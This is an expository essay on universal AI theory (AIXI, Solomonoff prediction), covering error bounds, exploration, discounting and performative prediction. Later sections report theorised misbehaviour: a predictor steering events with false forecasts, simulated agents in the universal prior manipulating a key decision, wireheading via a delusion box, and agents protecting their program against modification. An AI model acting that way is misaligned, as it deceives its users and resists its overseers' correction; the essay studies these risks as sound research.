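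Solomonoff's predictor cannot get into this position. Its programs print bits, so the weight behind a 0 and the weight behind a 1 add up to no more than the total. The predictor guesses the bit with more weight behind it, and if that guess is wrong, at most half of the weight survives. This is why it makes at most 100 wrong guesses when a 100-bit program prints the sequence. AIXI compares the chance of a reward after guessing 0 with the chance after guessing 1, but these come from two separate forecasts, so both can be tiny.

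The convergence theorem for ξ does not rule out this error either, because it covers only the actions the agent takes. In the example, AIXI predicts the result of its own guess almost perfectly, but it gives the other guess only a 4% chance of earning a reward, when that guess was certain to earn it.

### The bound of 2^K errors

Hutter proved that an agent using ξ makes finitely many errors if the sequence is deterministic and computable and the agent looks only one cycle ahead. If a K-bit program prints the sequence, a slightly longer one can read the agent's guesses, compare them with the sequence and return the correct rewards. If the comparison takes c extra bits, this longer program has a weight of at least α = 2^(−K−c), and the agent's observations never rule it out.

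When the agent guesses wrongly, the comparing program returns 1 for the other guess, so the programs that would have rewarded that guess have a combined weight of at least α. The agent chose the guess whose rewarding programs weighed more, so the programs that would have rewarded the wrong guess also weigh at least α. The reward of 0 eliminates all the programs that would have rewarded the wrong guess. Each error thus removes at least α from a total that started at no more than 1, so the agent can make at most 1/α = 2^(K+c) errors.

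For K = 100, the new bound is about 10^30 errors even without c, compared with about 139 under the predictor's loss bound. In any lifetime shorter than about 10^30 cycles, AIXI could be wrong every time and still satisfy the new bound. Hutter says that AIXI would not be good enough for realistic applications if the bound were sharp.

The result is also narrower than those for prediction. In *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, Hutter showed that if the informed predictor makes finitely many errors on a computable source, random or not, then so does Solomonoff's method. The bound for AIXI covers only deterministic sources and a horizon of one cycle. Hutter wants one choice of horizon for all tasks, and a single cycle is too short for most of them. A longer horizon complicates prediction because ξ also contains programs in which the current guess affects later bits. AIXI could give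 up a likely reward to test for such an effect, even though a passive environment has none.

Hutter has a "strong feeling" that a bound proportional to K exists, but admits to "only weak arguments" for it. The first is that the two decision rules look alike. The predictor picks the bit with the highest probability under its mixture, and AIXI picks the guess with the highest probability of a reward under ξ. This similarity is hard to rely on, since the halving argument fails despite it. The second is that he could not construct a sequence on which AIXI makes more errors than some constant times K. This is some evidence for the bound, but nobody can test it by running AIXI and counting its errors.

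In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, Hutter (2009) listed as still open the question of whether AIXI predicts as well as Solomonoff's scheme. In rough rankings of 28 open problems, he placed it eighth for importance and sixth for difficulty. Hutter, Quarel and Catt (2024) present their textbook *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* as partly a report on 20 years of progress. Its abstract does not mention a sharper bound for prediction tasks, but the abstract of a 500-page book could easily omit one.

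The difficulty disappears if the mixture contains only passive environments, because AIXI then reduces to Solomonoff's predictor. The agent still learns from experience and plans by expectimax in that case, so neither is enough to cause the difficulty. The difficulty comes from including programs that may respond to actions in any way, which AIXI needs for every other kind of task. So far it is a gap in what has been proved, and no one has exhibited a sequence that AIXI predicts badly.

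### Minimising an unknown function

Planning is useful in Hutter's next task, in which the agent submits an input y to an unknown function f and the environment returns f(y). The goal is a low value, so the reward is −f(y). The input could be a design for a car, with f as its production cost, or a molecule, with f as the difference between its taste and that of strawberry. In another of Hutter's examples, the agent shows paintings to a person to find ones the person likes. Nobody can write down f in that case, so the agent has to show a painting and wait for the person's judgment.

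His worked example has only two inputs, 0 and 1, and four possible values, 1 to 4. That makes 16 functions, all equally likely. Both inputs start with an expected value of 2.5, so the agent breaks the tie by trying 0 and finds that f(0) = 2. Four functions remain, one for each possible value of f(1).

An agent that looks one step ahead now compares a certain 2 with an expected 2.5 and chooses 0 again. It learns nothing new from this choice, so it faces the same comparison in the next cycle and repeats 0 forever.

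A planner with n cycles left also considers how it could use the result in later cycles. Repeating 0 gives a total of 2n. Trying 1 gives an average of 2.5 in the first cycle. With probability 1/4 the agent finds a value of 1 and stays with it. Otherwise it can return to 0, which has a value of 2. Each later cycle therefore averages 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 2 = 1.75, and the expected total is 2.5 + 1.75(n − 1).

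| Cycles left | Total from repeating 0 | Expected total from trying 1 first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.25 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 8 | 7.75 |
| 10 | 20 | 18.25 |
| 100 | 200 | 175.75 |

With three cycles left, the options are equally good, and with four or more, the planner tries the other input. The longer horizon alone changes the choice, as it did with L and R in the two-cycle example.

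The short-sighted agent goes wrong less often than this example suggests. If f(0) had been 1, staying there would have been right. If it had been 3 or 4, the agent would have tried the other input, because its expected value of 2.5 was lower. The agent misses the minimum for only one of the 16 functions, the one with f(0) = 2 and f(1) = 1. With that function, it gets a value 1 above the minimum in every cycle.

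Hutter attributes the contrast with sequence prediction to the feedback. A predictor sees the next bit whatever it guesses, but here the agent sees f only at the input it chose. A long horizon is therefore not enough to produce exploration, since AIμ gains nothing by exploring in the prediction task, whatever its horizon. Exploration also requires uncertainty about f, because an agent that knows f exactly has nothing to find out. In the travelling salesman problem, for instance, f is the length of a route through a given set of towns, and AIμ works through all the routes internally and outputs the shortest one in the first cycle.

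The planner in the 16-function example is given the true distribution over functions but not the function it faces, and this uncertainty is enough to make it explore. AIXI's uncertainty comes from the universal mixture ξ instead. In both cases, the probabilities measure how much remains unknown, and the horizon determines the value of finding it out.

How results are scored also matters. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* distinguishes several meanings of "minimising a function". If only the last value counts, a bad result from trying 1 does no harm before the last cycle, so the agent should explore even with just two cycles left. If the lowest value found at any time counts, the agent should try 1 even in its final cycle, because a bad result cannot replace the 2 it already has. Hutter thinks that most applications call for a good final answer,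 while the person looking at the paintings might prefer a good average. Exploring harms the score most when the average counts, as it does in the table.

A learning version of this agent uses a universal mixture over functions. Hutter also proved that, given a long enough horizon, it tries every input if there are finitely many, and infinitely many different ones otherwise. AIXI has no such guarantee in general and can stop exploring too early. There is no rigorous result on how good the learning agent's guesses are along the way. Its mixture has built into it that the same input always returns the same value, which AIXI would have to learn. Hutter expects this to make little difference, because the fact takes only a few bits to state.

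### One correct answer among N

Even an agent that explores perfectly can need a very long time to find the right action. Hutter illustrates this with a task that has N possible actions, one of which always gives a reward of 1 while the others always give 0. AIμ knows the right action and makes no errors. An agent that doesn't know it has to try the actions one by one, and in any order the right one may come last, after N − 1 errors. A random order only halves this number on average.

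Describing such an environment means specifying the right action, which takes about log₂ N bits if the action has no shorter description, so N is roughly 2^K. With 2^20 actions, K is about 20 and the agent may make 1,048,575 errors. Under the loss bound, Solomonoff's predictor makes at most about 28 errors on a sequence of the same complexity.

Since 2^K eventually exceeds every polynomial in K, no agent can have an error bound that is polynomial in K and holds for all deterministic environments. This limit applies to every agent that starts without knowing the answer, so neither AIXI's universal mixture nor its use of expectimax causes it. Hutter concludes that useful bounds for agents must either apply to a restricted class of tasks or depend on something besides the environment's complexity.

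The example also helps explain why the bound for prediction tasks is so weak. In the proof, each error removes a weight of at least α, and the same steps apply to the search among N actions, where roughly 2^K errors can actually occur. A proof of a linear bound would have to use a property of prediction that this search lacks. The obvious candidate is that a wrong guess at a bit reveals the right one.

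By contrast, a failed search attempt rules out only one of N actions. With 2^20 equally likely actions, the first failure supplies only 1.4 millionths of a bit of information. Games can have a milder form of the same problem. Hutter calculates that the result of a game supplies at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, and only if wins, losses and draws are equally common. A beginner who loses nearly every game learns much less from each result. Hutter suggests that a teacher reward individual moves and adjust the standard to the agent's ability, so that about half of the moves count as good.

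Observations can carry far more information than rewards. If the agent observes examples of questions with their correct answers, ξ can learn the relation between them without any reward. The agent then needs rewards only to learn that giving such answers earns reward. Hutter estimates that this takes a few bits, however complicated the relation is.

Hutter hopes to tighten bounds like 2^K in the same way. If the percepts of the first thousand cycles reveal all but 5 bits of the environment's description, a bound on the later errors might be near 2^5, or 32, instead of 2^K. This would require the weight of each environment after those cycles to match its remaining complexity, given what the agent has seen. Hutter points out that weights starting at 2^(−K) do not behave this way. He suggests that the property may hold if one groups nearly identical environments together, and lists this too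 among his open problems.

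## A predictor whose forecasts influence events

In Hutter's prediction tasks, the agent's guesses don't affect how the sequence continues, but people read and act on many real forecasts. A universal predictor whose forecasts were used this way would affect the world without having a planner, and it might then behave as if it had goals. Some scientists counted prediction as a kind of purposeful behaviour two decades before Solomonoff's paper.

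### Prediction as pursuit

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow classify behaviour using only an object's inputs and outputs in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943). They call active behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". The goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event. A clock has no such final condition, so it is not purposeful, but a target-seeking torpedo is. Some purposeful behaviour also uses feedback, meaning that signals from the goal correct it along the way.

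Prediction is one kind of purposeful behaviour with feedback. An amoeba just follows the source it reacts to, but a cat makes a first-order prediction when it runs towards where the mouse will be. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires a second-order prediction, because the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the target and the stone.

Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* traces the paper to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on an anti-aircraft predictor, which was meant to forecast where an aircraft would be when a shell reached it. This kind of prediction helps a system hit or catch something, whereas Solomonoff's predictor has no target and outputs only a probability.

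The 1943 definition, which Rosenblueth and his co-authors admit is vague, is loose enough to include the predictor anyway. One could interpret a match between forecast and event as the predictor's goal, and its updating after each bit as feedback. In a passive environment, the predictor can achieve this match only by changing its forecasts. If its forecasts influence events, it can also do so by changing the event.

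### A forecast that helps to cause the event

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because an authoritative forecast changes the economy it describes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, recount the reply Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon gave in 1954. Let R(p) be the outcome that follows when someone publishes the forecast p, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. If R is continuous, its graph must meet the line R(p) = p, so at least one forecast comes true when published.

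Suppose a forecaster publishes the probability p that a weekly concert will sell out. A higher forecast attracts more buyers, so the true probability is q = 0.2 + 0.6p. A forecaster who starts with p = 0 finds that 20% of concerts sell out and changes the forecast to 0.2. The rate then rises to 32%, and to 39.2% after the next correction. Each correction reduces the forecast's distance from 0.5 by a factor of 0.6, and a forecast of 0.5 matches the rate it causes.

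Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such a point performatively stable. They prove that repeated retraining converges to a unique stable point if the loss function is suitably curved and smooth and the data do not react too strongly to the model. For squared error in the concert example, the condition is met because 0.6 is less than 1.

The answer is different if forecasts are judged by their accuracy. If the forecast is p and the true probability is q, the expected squared error is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term measures how wrong the forecast is, and the second how unpredictable the event is.

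| Forecast p | True probability q | Error from a wrong forecast | Error from an uncertain event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.2275 | 0.2375 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.2275 | 0.2375 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The total equals 0.2 + 0.2p(1 − p), so the expected error is highest at p = 0.5, the only true forecast. An agent rewarded for accuracy compares the results of its possible announcements and chooses 0 or 1, both of which are false. Both give the same expected error, but the agent's choice determines whether 20% or 80% of the concerts sell out.

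This agent needs no lookahead, since each concert is a separate problem. It only has to compare actions, accounting for how each would change the event. (The same incentive can lead an agent that seeks accurate predictions to prefer surroundings that are easy to predict.) The self-correcting forecaster doesn't compare actions. It treats the latest rate of sold-out concerts as a fact about the world and adjusts its forecast to match.

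Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate the two mechanisms, which they call "learning" and "steering". Suppose the forecast moves from 0.5 to 1. If half the concerts still sold out, the error would double from 0.25 to 0.5, a loss in learning. But the new forecast also raises the sell-out rate to 80%, which lowers the error by 0.3, to 0.20. The steering gain of 0.3 exceeds the learning loss of 0.25, so the error falls overall.

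The agent forecasts 0 or 1 because its influence is strong. With weaker influence, its forecast is only somewhat more extreme than the true probability. Perdomo and colleagues use the example of a biased coin whose chance of landing heads depends on the forecast p. If that chance is 0.6 + 0.3(p − 0.5), the stable forecast, which matches the probability it produces, is about 0.64. The forecast with the lowest expected error is 0.75, but it produces a true probability of only 0.675.

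Squared error is a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster with no influence on events gets the best expected score only by reporting its true belief. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves that every such rule, not just squared error, can reward a forecast that is not self-fulfilling, even when exactly one self-fulfilling forecast exists. Under reasonable assumptions about how events respond to forecasts, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-fulfilling.

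### What Solomonoff's predictor can still guarantee

Solomonoff's predictor M does not compare possible forecasts, so it does not choose the one with the best expected score. But if people react to its forecasts, the distribution μ that generates the data depends on M, which no algorithm can compute. The theorem that M converges to the true probabilities assumes that μ is computable, so it no longer applies. The error bounds based on K(μ), the length of the shortest program that specifies μ, also no longer apply, because no such program exists.

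The bound on logarithmic loss still holds when forecasts influence events. Sterkenburg shows that a universal mixture's total loss stays within a constant of each computable predictor's on every sequence, however the sequence was produced.

This bound limits where M's forecasts for the concerts can settle. If they settled at 0.6, 56% of the concerts would sell out, and a short program that always forecasts 0.56 would do slightly better than M at each concert on average. Its lead would eventually exceed any constant, which contradicts the bound. The same argument rules out every value except 0.5, where the self-correcting forecaster settled. So with probability 1, M's forecasts settle at 0.5 if they settle at all, but the bound does not show that they settle.

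The bound compares predictors only on the sequence that M's own forecasts helped to produce. If half the concerts sell out, a program that always forecasts 1 does very badly on that sequence. Its squared error would have been lower than M's if people had read its forecasts instead, but the bound doesn't cover the concerts that would have followed. M can therefore satisfy the bound without achieving any of the reduction in error that was possible by using its forecasts to steer events.

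The surviving guarantee is of little use in a hostile environment. Suppose the environment always returns the bit to which M assigned the lower probability, as in Putnam's construction. M then loses at least one bit at every step. The bound still holds, but only because no computable predictor can do appreciably better than coin flipping on the resulting sequence.

No forecast can come true in that environment, because the environment's response jumps discontinuously from one bit to the other. Randomness can fix this. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes a machine that asks an oracle whether its own probability of printing a 1 is above or below one half, and then does the opposite. Either fixed answer would be false, but if the oracle answers with a fair coin flip, the machine prints a 1 half the time and the answer is consistent. Fallenstein and colleagues proved in 2015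 that there is a "reflective" oracle that answers all questions of this kind consistently, including those about machines that consult it.

### Oracles with several true answers

The opposite problem is that several different forecasts would each be correct if announced. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) gives the example of a founder who asks an oracle, a system that only answers questions, how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too. Announcing 0.1 would make the probability of success 0.1, and likewise for 0.9. An answer of 0.8 would also be correct, but that equilibrium is unstable.

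All three answers are honest in the sense that each is correct once the investors have read it, but they lead to very different futures. Heitzig worries that a capable system could learn to choose the answer that brings about the outcome it prefers. Solomonoff's predictor has no such preference. If it settled on one answer, that would be because of its prior weights and the early data, so the choice of universal machine could affect what happens to the startup.

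*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) would avoid the problem by asking for the probability on the assumption that the answer has no influence, for instance because someone deletes it immediately. Heitzig objects that the answer would then be wrong for the actual world, where the person who asks will read it. If 20% of concerts sell out when nobody publishes a forecast, the oracle would answer 0.2, but publishing that answer would raise the rate to 32%.

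Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities instead of a single one. It reports the smallest set that contains exactly the probabilities that could result if people acted on some part of the set. Such a set always exists. The report still influences events, but the rule allows only one report. In a version that uses intervals, and under a mild condition on how people respond, the interval runs from the probability without a forecast to the value that repeated correction would reach. For the concerts, it runs from 0.2 to 0.5.

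In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training a predictor to approximate Bayesian beliefs from a fixed dataset, without ever using the effects of its published answers as a reward. They argue that such a system can predict what agents will do without being an agent. They prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor if such predictors are rare among the possible ones and certain other assumptions hold. Someone could still build the predictor into an agent.

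Solomonoff's predictor meets part of this description, because its weights depend only on the prior and the data, not on whether an outcome is desirable. However, it does not meet the requirement of a fixed dataset when its forecasts change the events it learns from, as they do with the concerts.

### Agents inside the hypotheses

Even if a predictor has no preferences about outcomes, its forecasts might reflect the preferences of agents it simulates. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a 2016 blog post that the universal prior may give substantial weight to programs containing agents that want to influence its users. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) sets out the argument at length.

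A program's weight in M depends only on its length, not on how long it runs. A short program can therefore specify the physics of a simple universe, simulate that universe until intelligent life evolves, and read its output from some location there. Xu guesses from Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells governed by a few simple rules, that 10 to 1,000 bytes would be enough.

The inhabitants might realise that their universe is a short program and that anyone using a universal prior therefore gives it some weight. If they cared about other universes, they could simulate civilisations that use such a prior and copy the data that those civilisations feed into it. They would write the copy wherever they expect the program to read its output. The program would then predict well and keep its weight until the inhabitants changed a bit of the output to influence an important decision.

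The program that computes our universe must also specify which camera in it produced the data, which may take many bits. The other universe's inhabitants only need to imitate data that feed important decisions, in civilisations whose universal machine happens to give the inhabitants' universe a short description. Xu guesses that between one civilisation in a million and one in a billion uses such a machine, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Focusing on those cases would give the inhabitants an advantage of about 30 to 40 bits.

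The bound on M's errors limits only their total, so it does not rule out manipulation at a crucial moment. Suppose manipulative programs together have 1,000 times the weight of the honest one. They predict every bit correctly until the crucial decision, and then all predict the wrong bit. M gives the true bit a probability of about 1/1,000, a loss of about 10 bits. The true bit then eliminates the manipulative programs, but their one error may already have changed the decision.

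Xu argues that a program whose predictions are honest at first and later deviate need not be longer than one whose predictions stay honest. Nobody has to write the deviation into the program, because it results from what the inhabitants decide to do.

Michael Cohen raised a more serious difficulty, which he and Christiano debated in the comments on *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*. The inhabitants cannot see the output tape, so they do not know which events in their universe affect it. In Cohen's example, the machine has 80 output instructions with three options each, which gives 3^80 possibilities, or about 127 bits of uncertainty. The inhabitants cannot reduce this uncertainty by observation.

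Christiano answered that rules that read one camera on Earth also make up a tiny fraction of all possible output rules. The inhabitants don't need to know the true rule if they can control the output under many rules at once. For example, they could create the most energetic events in their universe, which a simple rule might well pick out. Nobody can calculate the fractions that the two sides are comparing.

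Another sceptic argues, in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, that the inhabitants would have to understand the prior well enough to control it, and do so with far less computing power than it takes to use the prior. A commenter replied that such gaps are common, because algorithms for the same problem often differ greatly in efficiency.

Wyeth (2025) came to take the argument more seriously in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*. Solomonoff induction does not assume that its data reach a computer inside the world, so the honest program needs bits to specify the sensor's location. A program for a universe whose inhabitants care only about decision makers needs no extra bits for most of that information.

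But Wyeth also says that the other universe must be simple, evolve intelligent life fairly early, and have a great deal of computing power. Its inhabitants must care a lot about influencing other universes, and may have to coordinate with rivals who are trying to do the same. Their hypothesis also loses weight each time a likely moment for interference passes without any. Wyeth guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'". The argument establishes a possibility that the convergence theorems do not exclude, but its strength depends on a difference between two program lengths that no one has worked out.

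Even if Christiano is right, the goals belong to agents inside a hypothesis and not to the system that weighs the hypotheses. In the toy mixture, program D printed 1111 and then 0s forever. If we replaced D with a program of the same length that simulates an agent who decides to print exactly those bits, M's forecasts would stay the same, because M depends only on each program's length and output. A single wrong bit would still eliminate the program, whatever its agent wanted.

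The distinction may not help someone who relies on the forecasts, but it helps locate the source of the problem, which is the predictor's class of hypotheses and their weights. AIXI would inherit the problem through its mixture ξ, and removing the planner would not fix it. The problem may extend beyond Solomonoff's method, since Matolcsi claims in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* that a more general argument can replace the part about Solomonoff induction.

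### Testing for a goal from the outside

Rosenblueth and his co-authors called behaviour purposeful if it could be interpreted as directed at a goal. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) calculates how probable such an interpretation is. It describes a system either as a device, which follows a rule from inputs to outputs, or as an agent, which plans how to reach a goal. Each description starts with a probability of one half, and Bayes' rule updates these probabilities as the system acts.

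The experiment applies the test to a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device rule determines each move from the triangle's last move and the contents of the cell in front of it, which allows about 10^14 rules. An agent has only four possible goals, one for each balloon, and plans the shortest route to its goal. Both devices and agents may make mistakes at an unknown rate. The table gives the negative logarithm of the probability that each description assigns to the moves, so a lower number means a better explanation.

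| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Following the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The odds in favour of the agent description are more than 900 to 1 for the direct path. They are even higher for the roundabout path, because a clumsy pursuit of a goal still explains 66 moves better than any simple reaction to walls does. When the triangle changes balloons, the result depends on whether the observer allows agents to change goals. If an agent must keep one goal, the agent description's score rises from 30.3 to 92.1, and the device description fits better.

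Orseau and colleagues also describe a universal version, which compares Solomonoff's mixture over all computable devices with an inverted AIXI that infers the reward function from the actions. This version has difficulty identifying agents. A planner is a program, so the device mixture includes one that consists of a planner and a goal. The device description's disadvantage relative to the agent description is therefore limited to about the length of the planner, however long the system pursues its goal.

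They suggest replacing Solomonoff's prior for devices with the speed prior, which also penalises long computations. That creates the opposite risk that everything will look like an agent, because the agent description isn't penalised for the computation its planning requires. To compensate, they would penalise the length of an agent's goal twice as heavily.

A test of this kind also needs enough variety in the system's surroundings. An agent that always forecasts a sold-out concert to reduce its error looks like a device that follows one fixed rule. But if confident forecasts put buyers off, so that the true probability is 0.8 − 0.6p, expected error is lowest at p = 0.5, and the agent switches to that forecast. The self-correcting forecaster settles at 0.5 in both cases, so an observer who had seen only the second case could not distinguish it from the agent.

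## Faults that remain when the environment is known: endless delay and the delusion box

A planner with perfect forecasts can still end up with no reward, or with a reward that nobody meant it to get. AIXI shares both faults with AIμ, which knows its environment, so neither better forecasts nor more exploration would remove them.

### The worker who never takes a holiday

In an example by Hutter, an agent that works for √l days in a row can then take l days of holiday. Each day of earned holiday gives a reward of 1, and every other day gives 0. If AIμ knows this rule and will live for 110 days, its best plan is to work for s days and take the remaining s² days off, where s + s² = 110. That gives 10 days of work and 100 of holiday. Shorter rounds would give less reward. For example, repeatedly working for two days and taking four off would give only 72 rewarded days.

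With a lifetime of 10,100 days, the best plan is to work for 100 days and then take a holiday for 10,000. Work takes up 1% of this lifetime, down from 9% in a shorter one, but the holiday starts later. As the lifetime grows without limit, so does the number of days worked before the holiday, and on any given day, work is the best action for every sufficiently long lifetime. An agent that always chooses the action favoured in this limit works every day and never gets a reward, which is the worst possible result. Hutter expects AIXI to discover the environment's reward rule by trying both actions and then to make the same mistake.

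Lattimore and Hutter (2011) use a simpler case in *Time Consistent Discounting*, where an agent can collect a single reward at a time of its choosing. The reward is 1/2 in the first cycle, 2/3 in the second, 3/4 in the third, and so on. Whichever cycle the agent chooses, waiting one more would earn more, so no plan is best. The reward approaches 1 as the wait gets longer, but an agent that waits forever gets 0. Wyeth and Hutter use almost the same example to show why they require continuous utility functions. Two agents can behave identically for a million cycles and still differ in total reward by almost 1, if one then collects the reward and the other never does.

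### What discounting repairs

Discounting removes this jump by making very distant rewards almost worthless. If the reward in cycle k has a weight of 0.9^k, the first four offers are worth 0.450, 0.540, 0.547 and 0.525, and later ones are worth less, so the agent takes the third. The table shows what the agent would do under other rules.

| Rule for weighting rewards | Offer taken |
|---|---|
| Equal weights, no limit | None |
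| Equal weights up to a fixed last cycle m | The last, m/(m + 1) |
| Only this cycle and the next count | None |
| Geometric, 0.9^k | The third, 3/4 |
| Geometric, 0.999^k | The 31st, 31/32 |
| Quadratic, 1/(k(k + 1)), offers start at age 1 | The first, 1/2 |
| Quadratic, 1/(k(k + 1)), offers start at age 100 | The seventh, 7/8 |

Hutter's worker also takes its holidays under geometric discounting. If it can start a new round after each holiday, the best routine for γ = 0.99 is 11 days of work followed by 121 of holiday. For γ = 0.999, it is 35 days of work followed by 1,225 of holiday. The environment is the same in both cases and provides no basis for choosing either value of γ.

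*General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) calls it "an illusion" that geometric discounting needs no lifetime or horizon. Half of the weight always lies within a fixed number of coming cycles, called the effective horizon. This is about 14 cycles for γ = 0.95 and 69 for γ = 0.99. Every such horizon is too short for some task. For example, looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess.

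The quadratic rule makes the horizon grow with the agent's age, since at age k half of the remaining weight lies in the next k cycles, but someone still has to choose how fast the horizon grows.

The agent that counts only this cycle and the next fails because it keeps changing its plan. In the first cycle it plans to take the second offer, but in the second cycle it also counts the third offer, which is better, so it waits. Lattimore and Hutter call such weights time-inconsistent. Human preferences are often time-inconsistent too. Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow.

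Lattimore and Hutter proved that an agent that knows its environment keeps to its plans exactly when the weights it uses at each age k equal those it used at the start, apart from a common factor. If the weights depend only on the length of the delay, only geometric discounting meets this condition. The quadratic rule also meets it, because it ties each weight to a date rather than a delay. Chess programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead do not meet it, but Lattimore and Hutter think this seldom causes serious trouble, since few games reward delay in this way.

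None of these rules changes the agent's predictions, so endless delay comes from planning. For a related reason, *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) runs its discounting experiments on AIμ, where uncertainty about the environment cannot affect the results.

Another option is to drop the discount and admit only environments whose expected rewards eventually shrink towards zero. Lattimore and Hutter find this elegant because a preference for early rewards can then be built into the environment. A discount, however, lets whoever controls the agent directly adjust how short-sighted it is. In 2003 Hutter was unsure how much the choice matters. He thought it might be enough to pick a huge but simple lifetime, such as 2^(2^16) cycles, or that the horizon might turn out to be a central problem for planning in any AI system.

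### The delusion box

An agent with a sensible horizon can still collect its rewards in a way nobody intended. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes a hypothetical device, the delusion box, that sits between the world and the agent's sensors. The box applies a function to each observation the world produces and passes the result to the agent. The agent chooses the function, because each of its actions includes a program for the box as well as an ordinary action on the world. At first, the box passes every observation on unchanged.

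The delusion box stands for any control a real agent might gain over its sensors or the hardware that delivers its reward. Using such control to get a high reward is known as wireheading, after experiments in the 1950s in which rats could stimulate the reward circuits in their own brains. The wiki entry *Delusion Box* notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel.

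Ring and Orseau compare four agents that all choose actions by expectimax and share a universal prior ρ over programs. The agents differ only in their utility function u(h), which scores each history h, and in when that score counts.

| Agent | Utility u(h) | When it counts | Uses the box? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The latest reward, from 0 to 1 | Equally over the next m cycles | Yes |
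| Goal-seeking | 1 in the cycle when the observations meet the goal, otherwise 0 | Half as much for each cycle of delay | Yes |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the predictor's most probable observation arrives, otherwise 0 | Equally over the next m cycles | Yes |
| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the prior weight of all programs that fit h | Only m cycles from now | Not consistently |

These results are "statements" supported by "arguments" rather than theorems with proofs. The arguments assume that the learning agents have explored enough to consider it likely that a delusion box exists.

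The reward-seeking agent, which includes AIXI, programs the box to return a reward of 1 in every cycle. Let P be the probability it assigns to having a box, and let r be the average reward it expects without using one. Its expected reward per cycle is at least P if it uses the box and at most P · r + (1 − P) if it doesn't. The upper bound assumes that a world without a box always gives a reward of 1. The agent therefore uses the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r), which is 2/3 if r is 0.5. AIμ knows that the box exists, so its P is 1, and it uses the box whenever r is below 1. The fault therefore isn't caused by uncertainty about the environment, though uncertainty can delay it.

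The goal-seeking agent has no reward signal, but its goal depends only on what it observes, so it programs the delusion box to display the shortest series of observations that meets the goal. Suppose that series takes 3 cycles and reaching the goal in the world takes 10. Because each cycle of delay halves the utility, the agent uses the box as soon as it assigns a probability above 2^(3 − 10), or 1/128, to the box's existence.

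The prediction-seeking agent makes the box display a sequence that is easy to predict. A universal predictor makes more errors in learning an environment with a small prior weight. The environments with a box have more total prior weight than the particular one the agent is in, so the agent can learn that it has a box with fewer errors than it would make in learning the rest of the world. Once it believes it has a box, it uses the box to replace the real observations, which might have led to more errors. Without a planner, the same predictor would keep receiving the real data and learning from them.

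The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many programs as possible. Suppose a real observation is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and either value would eliminate half of the remaining weight. The agent could instead make the box display a 1. Both agents make the same forecasts about these options. The prediction-seeking agent chooses the box because it expects to guess the displayed observation correctly every time and the real one only half the time. The knowledge-seeking agent chooses the real observation because it expects that observation to halve ρ(h) and the displayed one to leave it unchanged. Orseau explained in an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, that an agent can fake rewards but not knowledge, because it already knows whatever it would feed itself.

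The reward-seeking agent only has to falsify the reward, so it can still see the rest of the world. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, so they can no longer see threats to themselves in the world.

### When the environment can rewrite the agent

Ring and Orseau next let the environment read and change the agent's program. For comparison, they define a survival agent, whose utility is 1 while its program is the original one and 0 otherwise.

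Their result for the reward-seeking agent concerns a special case in which the only possible change to its program turns it into a "simpleton" that always sets the reward to 0. With the box, the agent gets a reward of 1 in every cycle as long as its program stays intact. Its utility is then the same as the survival agent's, so the two behave identically when they fully know the environment. AIXI's formula has no term for self-preservation, but the agent protects itself here because it plans ahead, controls its own reward and faces a threat to its program.

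If the only possible change makes the delusion box pass on the real observations, the prediction-seeking agent behaves much like a survival agent, because it would make many prediction errors after that change. But it needs information about the world to avoid threats, and taking in that information also causes prediction errors. The goal-seeking agent's behavior depends on its goal. It might first make itself safe by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and then use the box. It might also pursue the goal in the world, unless that is too dangerous.

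The knowledge-seeking agent also protects its program, because it has to stay intelligent to keep learning. Ring and Orseau argue that it is still not a survival agent, since staying intact does not guarantee that it will learn anything new. They conclude that it may be the best suited of the four for artificial general intelligence.

### Knowledge as a goal

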